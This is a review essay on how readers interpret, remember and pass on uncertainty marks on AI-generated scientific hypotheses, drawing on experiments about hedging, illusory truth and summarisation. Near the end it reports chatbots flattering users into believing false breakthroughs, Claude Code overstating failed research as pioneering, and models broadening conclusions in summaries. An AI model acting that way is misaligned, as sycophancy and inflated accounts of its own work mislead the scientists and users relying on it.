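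Readers' default of taking a flat statement as established may be stronger in some contexts than in others. They may be warier of a statement about the cause of a disease than of one naming a capital city, which somebody has certainly looked up. A heading such as "Ten ideas to test" would also change how they read the sentences under it.

### Learning what a mark means

Zhou and colleagues then had three new groups of 25 players play 50 rounds each, with feedback after every round. Players could now see Marvin's full answer. Relying on it earned a point if it was right and lost a point if it was wrong, while looking it up scored nothing. Half of the answers were wrong, so players could gain points overall only by using the marks.

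For one group, Marvin expressed certainty only when it was right and hedged only when it was wrong. These players mostly followed the marks from the start. After about 20 rounds, they relied on 99% of the confident answers and about 1% of the hedged ones.

A second group saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, after which the marks were always right. Following every mark would have given the correct choice in 75% of the early rounds and 100% of the later ones. The group averaged 76% in the early rounds and only 86% in the later ones. The few overconfident errors had made its members less sure what any of the marks meant, and they also relied on hedged answers more often than people in the comparison setting (9% against 3%), although every hedged answer they saw was wrong.

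For the third group, Marvin hedged five correct answers early on. These players did worse at first, averaging 66%, but recovered to 98%. In this game, overmarking lowered scores while it lasted but did little harm afterwards. Players didn't fully recover from overclaiming, even after 30 rounds of accurate marks. The groups were small, and the near-perfect scores are probably inflated because the researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude people who weren't trying.

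Readers of scientific hypotheses have far less chance than Marvin's players to learn how reliable a mark is. The players found out within seconds whether an answer was right, but someone who reads that SOD2 may reduce scarring in the heart could wait ten years to find out. A developer would have to replace that feedback, for example by defining each mark and publishing how often earlier statements with that mark turned out to be right.

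Readers also have trouble with the middle of the scale. When Zhou and colleagues tested some phrases that fall between certainty and doubt, people varied greatly in whether they relied on them. A conjecture needs a mark in this middle range because its reader should neither rely on it nor dismiss it, but the experiment didn't offer that choice. It is good evidence that people can tell "trust this" from "check this", but it doesn't show that they can tell a conjecture from a hypothesis offered for testing.

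### What readers infer from a full explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) studied complete explanations. In the study, 301 people each estimated the probability that a model's answers to 40 questions were right. Some questions were multiple choice and others were short-answer trivia. The researchers also recorded the model's internal confidence in each answer, which the participants never saw.

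The study compared the models' internal confidence with readers' confidence by calculating how often each was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The three models' internal confidence scored between 75% and 78%, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 59% to 60%. The explanations therefore conveyed very little of the models' useful information about which answers were doubtful.

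In further experiments, the explanations began with a version of "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence rose clearly with each step, so on average people recognise a middle level, even if they disagree about what to do with it. The opening words may not be the only cause, though, because the models often gave extra reasons for doubt in the "not sure" versions.

Longer explanations also raised people's confidence without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. That is a problem for hypotheses, since a speculative mechanism usually takes more explaining than a textbook fact. If a system spends one sentence on dopamine neurons and a paragraph on the invented enzyme, readers will probably think the enzyme is better supported. A structured entry might have the same effect, although a field that reads "Support: None" could cancel it.

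Steyvers and colleagues also estimated what would happen if a system matched its wording to its internal confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two happened to match, so nobody used such a system. In that subset, readers' confidence followed the models' accuracy more closely, but their answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across those experiments, when people overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. Readers who see from a mark that they shouldn't rely on a statement may still need help with what to do next.

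### Marking words, arguments or whole answers

A designer also has to decide how much text each mark should cover. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, each with an AI answer. Half of the AI answers were wrong. None of the participants worked in medicine, but they could follow links or search the web before deciding.

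A quarter of the participants saw no information about uncertainty, and another quarter saw one percentage for the whole answer. The third group saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a percentage for each. The fourth saw red shading on individual words, darker where the model gave the word a lower probability. In the table, an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the group with no display.

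| Display | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Percentage for whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09* | 61.7% |
| Diagram of arguments | 66.9% | 3.96* | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 73.0%* | 4.16 | 64.8% |

Shading made people agree with the AI more often, with no sign that this happened only when the AI was right. People agreed with wrong answers 57% of the time with shading and 52% without any display. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that marks on single words reassure people about the answer as a whole. This is plausible, since a few red words may make the rest look checked. However, the effect was only just significant and the researchers tested many outcomes, so it could be a fluke.

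By contrast, people seem to have used the diagram as a substitute for checking. Those who saw it clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group with no display, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. One participant explained that the AI had already summarised "all key information". A structured entry with fields for support and probability could easily have the same effect, even if every field is filled in honestly.

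None of the displays made people more accurate. This is weak evidence against marks in general, because these marks may have been poor. The researchers chose not to correct the models' tendency to be overconfident, since they wanted to test displays like those real systems might use. Some participants noticed that the AI's certainty "did not always match the quality of its answers". The displays also differed both in how much text they covered and in how certainty was measured. The shading came from the probabilities of individual words, while the percentages came from asking the model how sure it was.

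Marks may help readers more if they come with something to check. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that highlights doubtful words, sentences and connections in a long answer. It ranks them, explains what might be wrong with each and suggests how to find out. Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 used U-Lens on one answer and, on another, a simpler display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. In both cases, they could make up to five checks before passing the text to an imaginary teammate.

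With the sentence labels, participants used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on statements that contained no error, compared with 0.13 with U-Lens. With U-Lens, they also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29 and wrote better notes for the teammate. Their verdicts on the statements they checked were right 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, but with so few people, that difference could easily be chance. Several participants complained that the simpler label display marked too many sentences, which left them to choose among the marks themselves.

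U-Lens also made people less careful with the text it hadn't highlighted. One participant, asked about a possible error in an unmarked sentence, said "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another admitted to not reading the unmarked parts very carefully. If readers already take unmarked sentences as claims, they may trust them even more when the sentences around them are marked. A system that marks nine of its ten conjectures could therefore make readers more likely to mistake the tenth for a claim than if it had marked none.

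### What hedging costs the speaker

Research on science news gives developers some reason to worry that readers will lose trust in a system that repeatedly marks its statements as uncertain.

In *Framing COVID-19 Preprint Research as Uncertain* (2023), Ratcliff, Fleerackers and colleagues adapted a *Scientific American* article about whether people who get no side effects from a COVID-19 vaccine are still protected. They wrote four versions, with or without hedging and with or without a note that the study was a preprint, meaning other scientists had not yet reviewed it. In April 2021, 415 American adults each read one version.

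Hedging lowered trust in the scientists from 4.02 to 3.83 on a five-point scale, and intention to get vaccinated from 5.60 to 5.15 on a seven-point scale. These effects are small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, but the drop in intention is still troubling because the hedges were about the link between side effects and protection, not whether the vaccine worked. Every version also quoted a researcher saying that a lack of side effects was no reason to worry. Doubt about one statement seems to have spread to another. In the Parkinson's answer, a hedge on the gut origin could likewise make a reader less sure about the dopamine neurons, so the wording should make clear which statement the hedge applies to.

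The preprint note had no detectable effect on any measure, including how uncertain the science seemed. The article briefly explained the term "preprint", but only about a quarter of participants later defined it in any of the ways the researchers were looking for. A tag such as "Conjecture" or "L1" could fail in the same way unless the system spells out its meaning, as in "there is some evidence for this, but not enough to be sure".

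Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019), in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, found little sign that caveats put people off. They gave people short science stories with and without a closing caveat. A general caveat about the need for more research lowered readers' estimates of the researchers' confidence by about 14 points out of 100, and a caveat that added a specific reason lowered them by about 19. Neither kind made the stories less interesting or harder to understand. In a mock newsroom, 29 journalism students were as likely to recommend press releases with caveats as those without.

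The researchers also tried caveats that made no sense. One story reported that testosterone reduces empathy, with the caveat that it also increased activity in a brain region whose function scientists debate, which doesn't limit the finding. When a phrase such as "one caveat" introduced sentences like this, readers' estimates of the researchers' confidence fell by about 6 points. The estimates didn't fall when the same material was presented as an exciting development. It's useful that readers can pick up caution from a caveat they don't understand, but it also means that a system can look careful by adding empty caveats, much like the performed hesitancy that Bakhshi found in AI essays.

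Hedging does clearer harm when the evidence is strong. Hunsberger, Geraci and Vaid (2026), in *Communicating scientific findings with the public*, tested how well different phrasings corrected misconceptions about health. Tentative phrases such as "evidence suggests" worked, but assertive ones such as "this is proven" worked better and were more convincing. A hedge on a conjecture is meant to make it less convincing, but a needless hedge on a finding with enough support to be stated as a claim leaves some readers with a false belief they might have given up.

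### Different kinds of doubt

How readers react depends a lot on what a speaker admits to being unsure about. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) sorts 68 experiments, with nearly 39,000 participants, by type of uncertainty. The examples about SOD2 below are invented.

| What the text admits | Example | Usual effect on belief and trust |
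|---|---|---|
| Experts or studies disagree | "Scientists dispute whether SOD2 reduces fibrosis." | Negative or none |
| A result has a range or probability | "There is a 65% chance that SOD2 reduces fibrosis." | Positive or none |
| Something is unknown | "Nobody has tested this outside Europe." | Mixed |
| Any finding may change | "This is the best estimate we have for now." | Mixed, with few experiments |

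This pattern has some exceptions. In one experiment in the review, numerical ranges made people trust the source more but see it as less expert. In another, disagreement improved people's view of the state of scientific knowledge.

The review also counts any drop in belief or certainty as "negative", which can mislead anyone designing marks. It lists Bott and colleagues' work among the negative results because caveats made the researchers seem less sure, which is what caveats are meant to do. Of the seven publications that Gustafson and Rice list as finding negative effects when a text admits a gap in knowledge, four found only reduced certainty of this kind, so the evidence that admitting gaps harms a speaker is weaker than it looks from the count.

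Hedging can even improve a speaker's reputation. The review covers a 2008 experiment by Jakob Jensen with 601 participants, who trusted scientists more when news reports of cancer research included its limitations. Ratcliff and colleagues add that, in several studies, hedging made news articles more credible only when the doubts came from the scientists who had done the research. Doubts from outsiders may have looked like disagreement. An AI system would therefore do better to write "the evidence comes from one cohort" than "some experts are not convinced", unless experts do disagree, in which case it should say so.

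Speakers seem to lose the least trust when they express doubt as a number. But Terranova and colleagues found that the percentages models state are less well calibrated than their verbal hedges, so a model could keep its readers' trust while giving them a poorly calibrated probability.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Bott and colleagues asked whether stories were interesting and whether the researchers in them sounded confident. They didn't ask whether readers trusted those researchers or would act on the story, which is where Ratcliff and colleagues found a drawback to hedging. Both results can be right, because a reader can find a hedged story just as interesting and still be a little less willing to act on it.

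Reactions to hedging depend on the audience too. In Ratcliff and colleagues' vaccine experiment, hedging reduced trust only among people who were less inclined to want to hear about scientific uncertainty, who made up between 40% and 56% of the sample depending on the measure. Among the 9% who most strongly saw medical knowledge as something that changes, hedging slightly improved attitudes to the vaccine. The timing probably mattered as well, since participants were reading during a pandemic about a vaccine they might soon be offered.

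The difference in tasks may explain why marks affected Marvin's players so strongly and the people with medical questions so weakly. The players had almost nothing to go on but the wording, while the people with medical questions had an explanation, links and a search engine, and many said that they already knew AI could be wrong and checked its answers anyway. Marks probably matter most when readers can't check for themselves. Even an expert may find nothing to look up about a new hypothesis, so its readers are more like Marvin's players.

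Small differences in phrasing can also matter. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a finding by Kim and colleagues that "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. Scientific prose favours the impersonal version, so models that imitate it may be using the less effective mark.

### Scientists judging hypotheses

Nearly all of this evidence comes from members of the public and students, who were reading news or answering questions with known answers. Bao and colleagues had thousands of scientists rate AI hypotheses, but to judge the ideas rather than to compare ways of marking them. Working scientists may well react differently. They have more practice with hedged prose, and they are probably more like the readers who expect medical knowledge to change. But that practice may also have taught them to skip over "may" as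 a formality.

Scientists also face a different decision, because relying on a hypothesis usually means spending money and months on it. A well-designed mark on an unlikely idea shouldn't necessarily put them off if the test is cheap. A useful experiment would give immunologists a fixed budget to divide among AI hypotheses that other laboratories had already tested, but whose results were not yet published. The researchers could vary the marks at random and see which led the immunologists to spend the money well.

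## Whether readers remember that an idea was speculative

People often act on a hypothesis some time after reading it. A biologist might read the Parkinson's answer on Monday, with the bacterial enzyme clearly marked as an idea for testing. When she plans an experiment on Thursday, she may remember the enzyme but forget that it was speculative. She could also misremember a well-supported finding from the same answer as a guess. Psychologists have produced both errors in experiments.

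### How a label comes apart from its statement

*Does wording matter?* (Pillai, Brown-Schmidt and Fazio, 2021) explains how labels get lost using the *schema-plus-tag model*, an account of how people process negation. Someone who reads "they do not feel cold" first forms the idea of people feeling cold, then attaches a negative tag to it. The link between the two can weaken over time, leaving the idea without its tag. A mark on a hypothesis could disappear in the same way. Someone who reads "It would be worth testing whether a bacterial enzyme triggers Parkinson's" can easily picture the enzyme, but not the opening words.

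Psychologists disagree about how people treat a statement before they have tagged it as true or false. *Processing of veracity cues* (Antes, Schwan and Huff, 2025) describes two models that Daniel Gilbert and colleagues compared in the early 1990s. In the *Spinozan* model, people accept a statement as true as they understand it, and reject it afterwards only if they have attention to spare. In the *Cartesian* model, they store it without a truth value and assess it later. A reader who forgot the tag would believe the statement on the Spinozan model and have no opinion about it on the Cartesian one. Gilbert's results favoured the Spinozan model, because distracted people remembered false statements as true more often than they remembered true ones as false. But other researchers found that this bias disappeared when people could answer "unsure", so at least some of it may have been guessing.

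Familiarity also makes statements seem truer, with or without a label. This is called the *illusory truth effect*, and the usual explanation is that people find a statement easier to process the second time and mistake this ease for a sign of truth. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated the effect on truth ratings at 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for a bias towards positive results in small studies. If ratings follow a bell curve, an average repeated statement would score higher than about 64% of new ones. The effect was no smaller when people met the same idea in different words, so an AI system probably can't avoid it by paraphrasing.

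### Doubtful statements that later seem truer

Readers may find a statement more believable after seeing it once, even if it was marked "improbable". In the four studies in *When the Unlikely Becomes Likely* (Stanley, Yang and Marsh, 2019), people rated statements they had read with qualifiers two days earlier as more likely to be true than new ones. The first study included qualifiers with opposite meanings, such as "certain" and "impossible". In the other three, every qualifier cast doubt on its statement.

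Two days after people read that a statement was improbable, it seemed truer to them than comparable statements they had never read. If this also happens in science, the biologist might find the enzyme more plausible on Thursday because the system told her on Monday that it was improbable.

Three further studies by Stanley and colleagues suggested that the effect did not depend on whether people remembered the qualifiers. They concluded that the statements were easier to read because people had read them before, and that this ease explained the ratings. If they are right, helping readers remember that an idea was marked as speculative may not be enough, because they also have to use that information when they judge the idea.

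People gave doubtful statements higher ratings than new statements, but they may still have thought most of the doubtful ones were false. A rise from "almost certainly wrong" to "probably wrong" would produce the same pattern.

Other experiments also suggest that qualifiers offer more protection than this. Ye and colleagues found seven effect sizes for qualifiers that cast doubt and give an average of −0.57. This seems to be the change relative to statements with no cue about their truth, for which the illusory truth effect was 0.43. The remaining effect would then be

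0.43 − 0.57 = −0.14,

which means that people rated the doubtful statements slightly less true than new ones. The uncertainty in the −0.57 gives a range of about −0.44 to 0.14, so a small effect in the direction that Stanley and colleagues found is still possible. Across the whole review, about three quarters of the effect sizes with a known delay come from tests on the same day, when people probably still remember many of the labels. A qualifier therefore seems to weaken the illusion on average, but it would be unwise to rely on one to prevent it for days.

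### Guessing a forgotten label

People who can't remember how strongly a text worded something may assume it used the wording such texts usually use. In *Clinically studied or clinically proven?*, Murphy, Schwartz and colleagues (2023) showed 316 adults an advertisement for a brain-health supplement for one minute. It described the ingredients as "clinically proven", "clinically studied" or neither. After sorting digits for a minute, participants tried to pick the phrase they had seen from five options. The table combines the "clinically" and "scientifically" versions of each answer.

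| Advertisement said | Chose "proven" | Chose "studied" |
|---|---|---|
| "Clinically proven" | 56% | 34% |
| "Clinically studied" | 49% | 39% |
| Neither | 50% | 36% |

Half of those who read "studied" reported "proven", but people who had seen neither phrase chose "proven" just as often, so this is not good evidence that memory strengthened the claim. Most participants had probably not taken in the phrase and guessed from what supplement advertisements tend to say. Only 26% picked the right option, compared with the 20% expected by chance, and they were no more confident than those who picked a wrong one. Since the delay was only a minute, the experiment is probably better evidence about words that readers never noticed than about words that they forgot over time.

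We can describe this kind of error with a simple model. Let *m* be the chance that a reader remembers a statement's label, and *g* the chance that a reader who doesn't remember it guesses "speculative". Then:

- chance of remembering a speculation as speculation = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *g*
- chance of remembering a fact as speculation = (1 − *m*) × *g*

Marking an idea as speculative is useful later only if readers remember speculations as speculative much more often than they misremember facts as speculative.

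*m* may be especially low for conjectures. Antes and colleagues describe an experiment by Nadarevic and Erdfelder in which people remembered the status of statements better when they were labelled true or false than when they were labelled uncertain. The label "uncertain" may be less memorable because it leaves open what the reader should believe.

Readers may also not notice that they have forgotten an idea was speculative. *Do we really remember the truth?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation, describes experiments in which stories contained details labelled true or false. People were more likely to forget the details labelled false or misremember them as true, and they were often highly confident in these errors. A biologist who has forgotten that the idea about the enzyme was marked as speculative might therefore see no need to go back and check.

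Readers who forget that an idea was speculative can't always work it out from the evidence. Undergraduates who read health articles remembered the evidence less well when an article drew a causal conclusion from a correlation than when it drew one from an experiment. They remembered the evidence equally well whether an article understated an experimental result or worded it accurately. An overclaim may therefore leave readers with a strong conclusion and a poor memory of the weak study behind it.

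### Facts remembered as speculation

Brand, Scholl and Meyerhoff (2022), in *In Case of Doubt for the Speculation?*, found that people tended to remember facts in news headlines as speculation. Participants read headlines that explained various events, some stating the explanation as fact and others presenting it as still under investigation, and then took memory tests. Theories of language processing suggest the opposite result, that people should tend to mistake speculation for fact because they have to picture a speculation as true in order to understand it.

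The wording had no such effect on belief. Both kinds of headline made people believe the explanation more than if they had been given none, and by the same amount. This fits reasonably well with what Stanley and colleagues found, since in both cases people gave some credence to an idea whose wording called for caution. It also means that a reader might remember that an idea was speculative and still believe it as much as before.

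In *When Linguistic Uncertainty Spreads Across Pieces of Information* (2023), Brand, Meyerhoff and colleagues tested whether surrounding headlines affect how certain people remember a fact to be. In four experiments, people read only factual headlines, only speculative headlines with words such as "might", or a mixture. Those who read the mixture remembered the facts as less certain than those who read only factual headlines did, even though the speculative headlines covered unrelated topics. This happened even when only 6 of the 24 headlines were speculative, and the error grew linearly with their number.

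Putting the facts first didn't prevent the error, because the speculation that followed still seems to have changed how people remembered them. This is awkward for a format like eLife's, which keeps speculation in its own subsection. A heading makes it clear during reading that the text is speculative, but it may do less to keep readers from misremembering the established findings later.

Brand and colleagues explain the result as uncertainty spreading from one statement to another in memory. Guessing may also contribute. If people who have forgotten a label guess "speculative" more often when they have read more speculation, *g* rises with the share of speculative headlines, and the number of facts remembered as speculation also rises linearly.

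The model also gives a rough estimate of the harm overmarking could do. In the earlier example of 40 well-supported findings and 60 speculative statements, suppose readers remember 40% of the labels and otherwise guess "speculative" in proportion to how many marks they saw.

| | Only the 60 speculative statements marked | 20 findings marked as well |
|---|---|---|
| Share of statements marked | 60% | 80% |
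| Unmarked findings remembered as speculative | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% | 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% |
| Wrongly marked findings remembered as speculative | None to remember | 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 88% |
| All findings remembered as speculative | 36% | 68% |

The 40% figure is made up, so only the pattern matters. Marking established findings as speculative does the most damage to those findings, but it also makes readers less sure of the findings the system left unmarked. The players in Zhou and colleagues' study recovered from needless hedges, but they got feedback after every round, unlike someone recalling a hedged report a week later.

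Accurate marks can also make readers doubt the established findings nearby, but leaving them out would present every conjecture as a claim. Including less speculation might be a better way to reduce that doubt. If a user asks what is known about Parkinson's disease, the system could offer one or two ideas for testing instead of 20. The risk is probably greatest for new findings. A neurologist already knows that dopamine neurons die in Parkinson's, so a page of guesses after that statement won't make her doubt it, but she has no such knowledge to help her judge a result that a system like Kosmos has just produced.

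### Labels before or after the statement

Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021), in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, tested when a label should appear. In two experiments, 2,683 people rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false headlines. Some saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some alongside it, and others just after rating it. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the headlines again without tags.

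Tags after the headline reduced errors by 25.3% compared with no tags, and tags alongside it reduced them by 8.6%. Tags before it increased errors by 6.6% in one experiment and reduced them by 5.7% in the other. Brashier and colleagues think a late tag works as feedback, because readers form a view, learn whether they were right, and then remember the answer better, especially if it surprises them.

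The experiment is better evidence for confirming facts after people have judged them than for having an AI system leave its marks of doubt until the end. Late tags did better than simultaneous ones mostly on the true headlines, which people believed more a week later if the tag had come late. For the false headlines, the difference was too small to be statistically significant.

Pillai and colleagues found no effect on memory when they moved the verdict within a short message. They rewrote real posts by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact so that the verdict came either early ("No, this Florida school did not...") or late ("A viral story claims... False."). They expected people to remember early verdicts longer, but people remembered both kinds after a week and had begun to forget both at similar rates after three weeks.

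The two results are compatible if the verdict's position in the text matters less than whether readers judge the claim before seeing the verdict. When the tag came late, Brashier and colleagues' participants had already rated the headline's accuracy. Pillai and colleagues' participants saw the claim and the verdict together and rated how interesting the post was. If this explanation is right, readers will remember that an idea was speculative about as well when the sentence begins with "it would be worth testing whether" as when it ends with "but nobody has tested this".

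Warnings given in advance may have another weakness. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* describes an experiment in which people saw warnings before, during or after false headlines. When tested later, people who had seen the warning first believed a headline more if they remembered it better. People who had seen the warning afterwards showed no such link.

Older research on persuasion also gives a reason to be careful with late warnings. During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and colleagues showed American soldiers a propaganda film and found that some opinions had shifted further after nine weeks than after five days. Psychologists call this delayed persuasion the *sleeper effect*. In the standard explanation, a *discounting cue*, such as an untrustworthy source, weakens the message's influence at first, and the message becomes more persuasive as people stop associating it with the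 cue.

Other researchers often failed to reproduce the sleeper effect. Anthony Pratkanis and colleagues obtained it reliably in the 1980s when people paid attention to the arguments, met the discounting cue only after the message, and rated the source's trustworthiness straight away. In a 2004 meta-analysis, Kumkale and Albarracín found that the effect was stronger when the message was persuasive and the cue was strong enough to suppress the message's influence at first.

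A long speculative explanation with a disclaimer at the end could meet several of these conditions. A reader might follow a page of plausible reasoning about an enzyme, learn in the last line that there is no evidence for it, and gradually forget that line. A headline contains hardly any argument, so it has less persuasive force to regain once a disclaimer is forgotten. For a long hypothesis, it is probably safest to state its status both before the argument, so that people read it critically, and after it. Nobody seems to have tested this combination on hypotheses.

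### Forgetting that the idea came from an AI

A reader may also forget where an idea came from. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026), 184 people proposed solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the oceans. Each participant produced 40 ideas a few words long, half of them with a chatbot, and then wrote a sentence about each idea, again with the chatbot's help half the time. About a week later, participants saw the sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether AI had helped with the idea and whether it had helped with the sentence. The table gives the researchers' estimates of how often participants were right about the idea.

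| Idea | Sentence | Right about where the idea came from |
|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92.4% |
| Own | With AI | 64.0% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% |
| With AI | Own | 37.7% |

The lowest figure is well below the 50% expected from guessing. When the chatbot had supplied the idea and the participant had written the sentence, most people thought the idea was their own. They saw only the sentence during the test, so they may have recognised their own writing and assumed that the idea was theirs too. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

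Zindulka and colleagues fitted a model, similar to the one above, that separates remembering from guessing. It suggests that when people recognised an item, they remembered where its idea came from only 39% of the time and otherwise guessed. When they guessed, they were slightly more likely to say the idea was their own.

Scientists often use AI in the way that produced the worst memory, by restating a system's hypothesis in their own words in a notebook or grant application. But forgetting where a hypothesis came from is different from forgetting that it is speculative. A scientist could forget that a chatbot suggested the hypothesis and still know that it is untested, or remember the chatbot and wrongly believe that it had found evidence.

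Zindulka and colleagues tested only whether people remembered the source of an idea. Forgetting the source could plausibly also affect how speculative a scientist later judges the idea to be. If she thinks the enzyme was her own idea, she may assume that it came from something she read or saw in the laboratory, and give it more credit than an unsupported idea deserves. She also won't think to check the original answer, where it was marked as conjecture.

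### Helping readers remember

No published study seems to have tested whether people remember, days later, which AI-generated hypotheses were labeled speculative. The closest experiments used trivia, news headlines, advertisements and short stories. They support some remedies, while others are only reasonable ideas.

Asking readers to judge a statement when they first see it has the broadest support. In Ye and colleagues' review, the illusory truth effect was 0.10 when people had rated truth at first reading, compared with 0.42 when they had done an unrelated task. This protection seems to last only about two days. Few users would put up with rating every sentence, but an AI system could ask "How likely do you think this is?" before it shows the status of an important hypothesis. The mark would then also serve as feedback on the reader's answer.

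In the review, general warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference, whether people saw them before reading or before the later test. This is another reason not to rely on one disclaimer for a whole answer. Simple "false" labels had no reliable effect either, although this result rests on only five effect sizes. Telling people after a delay that a statement was false worked much better, with an average change of −1.12 across seven effect sizes.

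Some evidence also supports reminding readers of the claim being corrected. *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* describes earlier work in which Wahlheim and colleagues showed people corrections of false headlines, some with a reminder of the original headline, labelled as false. These reminders helped people remember that a correction had occurred and made them believe the correct details more. A system that withdraws or downgrades a hypothesis should therefore name the old version and explain what was wrong with it.

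An easier option is to phrase the idea as a question. Ye and colleagues mention that repetition did not reliably make headlines seem truer when they were phrased as questions. "Does a bacterial enzyme trigger Parkinson's disease?" contains no assertion for the reader to remember as true. This phrasing might suit hypotheses offered for testing, but it suits conjectures less well because readers can't tell from a bare question that there is some evidence for the idea.

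The most promising remedy is probably to repeat the mark when the reader is about to use the idea, though this is untested. If familiarity affects judgement even when people remember the qualifier, they need to see the mark when they make the judgement. When the biologist returns on Thursday and asks for help with her experiment, the system could begin by saying that there is still no evidence that the enzyme exists. Repeating the idea makes it more familiar, but Pillai and colleagues report that earlier studies found no sign that short fact-checks increased belief in the false claims they restated.

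Software could also store a hypothesis's status so that nobody has to remember it. Zindulka and colleagues mention HaLLMark, a writing tool that keeps a history of a writer's prompts and the AI's contributions. A similar tool for research could store each hypothesis with its source, its evidence and the date of its last assessment, and show this entry whenever the hypothesis came up in a later conversation. The date matters because the hypothesis may have failed a test since then. Nobody seems to have tested whether such entries improve scientists' decisions. An entry also helps only if it stays attached to the hypothesis when someone rewrites the text.

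Stored labels should also appear in figures. *Do we really remember the truth?* reports that people had particular trouble recalling that a detail was false if they had read it as text and later saw it as a picture. A biologist might read a marked paragraph about the enzyme, later see the enzyme in a diagram of how Parkinson's develops, and not connect the two. The arrow from the enzyme to the disease therefore needs its own mark.

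## How marks are lost when statements are summarised and repeated

A scientist who remembers that an idea was speculative can still repeat it without saying so, and the next reader sees only what the scientist wrote. The table follows the invented enzyme from the Parkinson's answer through four retellings. The wording is made up, but each change resembles ones that people have reported.

| Where | Wording | What changed |
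|---|---|---|
| Original answer | It would be worth testing whether a bacterial enzyme in the small intestine triggers Parkinson's by cutting alpha-synuclein into fragments that clump together. | |
| Later in the conversation | A drug that blocks the enzyme might slow Parkinson's. | "Worth testing whether" has gone, and "a bacterial enzyme" is now "the enzyme". "Might" applies only to the drug. |
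| AI summary | An enzyme from gut bacteria may trigger Parkinson's, which makes it a promising drug target. | "May" suggests that there is some evidence. |
| Citing paper | Gut bacteria trigger Parkinson's through an enzyme that cuts alpha-synuclein. | "May" has gone, and a reference to the summary stands in its place. |
| News item | Scientists have discovered that an enzyme in the gut could trigger Parkinson's. | "Could" is a new hedge, but "discovered" is false. |

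The news item contains more hedges than the citing paper, but its readers still can't tell that nobody has discovered anything. The most damaging change came at the first step, because "the enzyme" implies that the enzyme exists, and none of the later writers had an obvious reason to question that.

### Later in the same conversation

A chatbot can usually read the earlier messages when it replies, so the original mark may still be there when it mentions "the enzyme". But if the user asks about doses, side effects and experiments, then to be useful, each answer has to assume the hypothesis is true. After twenty such answers, most of the text about the enzyme is written as if it were real.

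Some users end up convinced that they have made a breakthrough. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025), a forum post by eggsyntax, lists common signs of this. The conversation has often run to more than eight turns, or the chatbot's memory is switched on. The user has usually not published research in the field. The chatbot may have told the user that their doubts, which are a reason for caution, show the idea is valid.

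The post is advice based on anecdotes. It gives no counts and doesn't show when in a conversation the caution disappeared. When one commenter asked whether such people exist, eggsyntax replied only that the typical claimed breakthrough isn't real but that some could be. The post does link to a *New York Times* report of one case. This is reasonable evidence that the problem occurs, but it doesn't show how often, or whether chatbots cause the belief or mostly encourage people who already held it.

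Its main suggestion is also a rough test of whether the long conversation made the idea seem stronger than it is. The user gives a written summary of the idea to a different model, with no memory of the discussion, and asks for a critical assessment without mentioning whose idea it is. If the new model is far more sceptical, the conversation probably did make the idea seem stronger. Eggsyntax warns against taking the criticism back to the first chatbot, which may argue it away.

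AI agents can overstate results even without an enthusiastic user. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes four attempts at autonomous research in which models reported success despite clear failures. While writing papers, Claude Code would call the work "the first ever paper" in its area, regardless of what it had produced. The researchers suspect this comes from training models to be agreeable, but they didn't test this.

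### AI summaries

A summary has to leave things out, and the limits on a finding are easy to omit. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion:

- a statement about particular or counted people becomes a *generic*, an unquantified statement about a whole category, such as "statins reduce the risk of heart attacks"
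- the past tense becomes the present, so that a result from one sample seems to hold generally
- a description becomes a recommendation

In one abstract, researchers reported that a procedure for patients at risk of losing a limb "was safe and could be performed successfully". DeepSeek's summary called it "a safe and effective treatment option". Surgeons can perform a procedure successfully without helping the patient, so "effective" is a new claim.

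Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one of these broad conclusions. When Peters and Chin-Yee simply asked for a summary, the numbers were much higher for most of the newer models:

| Source | Texts with a broad conclusion, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 |
| DeepSeek | 46 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 |

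Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because, in their statistical model, its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. That recommendation seems too favourable to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which doubled the number of broad conclusions.

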